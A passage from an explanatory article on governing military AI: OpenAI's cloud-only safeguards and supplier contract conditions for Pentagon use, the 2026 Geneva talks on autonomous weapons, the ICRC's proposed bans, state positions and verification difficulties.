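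OpenAI also described technical safeguards, under which its models would run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety filters and with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. Running only in the cloud may prove a firmer limit than the wording, because a model in a distant data centre cannot steer a drone that has lost its link. But the same model could still recommend targets to a headquarters with a good connection. The filters are also restrictions that a supplier builds into its product, so on the D.C. Circuit's reading a later defense secretary might call them manipulation too, even though the Pentagon agreed to them.

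In principle, contracts can cover more uses than either the directive or a treaty, because a supplier can attach conditions to any use of its model, from drafting memos to firing missiles. But the buyer can change suppliers, secrecy can hide a breach, and a company under financial pressure can drop its conditions in the next contract. NSPM-11 adds to that pressure by directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

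### Two more years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In September 2026 its group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether the instrument should be legally binding. The group's earlier drafts defined the weapons as systems that identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks.

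The convention's review conference ended on 21 November. It gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, and possibly on other measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to one is "still open", according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

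The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Under these rules, a drone that hunts for soldiers by itself would be illegal, while a ship's gun that fires at missiles could stay in service with restrictions.

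The proposal has wide support, but a state can favour negotiations without wanting to give up the weapons. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. At the conference, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The Congressional Research Service counts only about 30 that have called for a complete ban in advance.

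The United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules, according to an Anews explainer. The United States does not support a ban, and in a 2018 paper it argued that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient. The US argument has some force, as the terminal guidance of drones shows, but it supports using the technology carefully more than it supports having no treaty. A treaty could forbid machines from selecting people as targets and still allow them to guide weapons more accurately to a target that a person has chosen.

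Verification is a harder problem for supporters of a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's search mode is switched on. A binding rule would still help prosecutors after an unlawful attack and give governments a reason to refuse exports. Those benefits would be limited if the countries with the largest arsenals stayed out, which is an argument for keeping them in consensus-based talks, even though consensus lets them delay. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as an alternative, where a majority could start negotiations without those countries.

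Even the strongest treaty under discussion would cover only part of the control role. Like the directive, it would leave out driverless supply trucks and lists of names that an officer approves in 20 seconds. The US State Department's 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader and applies to military AI in general, including decision support. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but it is not legally binding.
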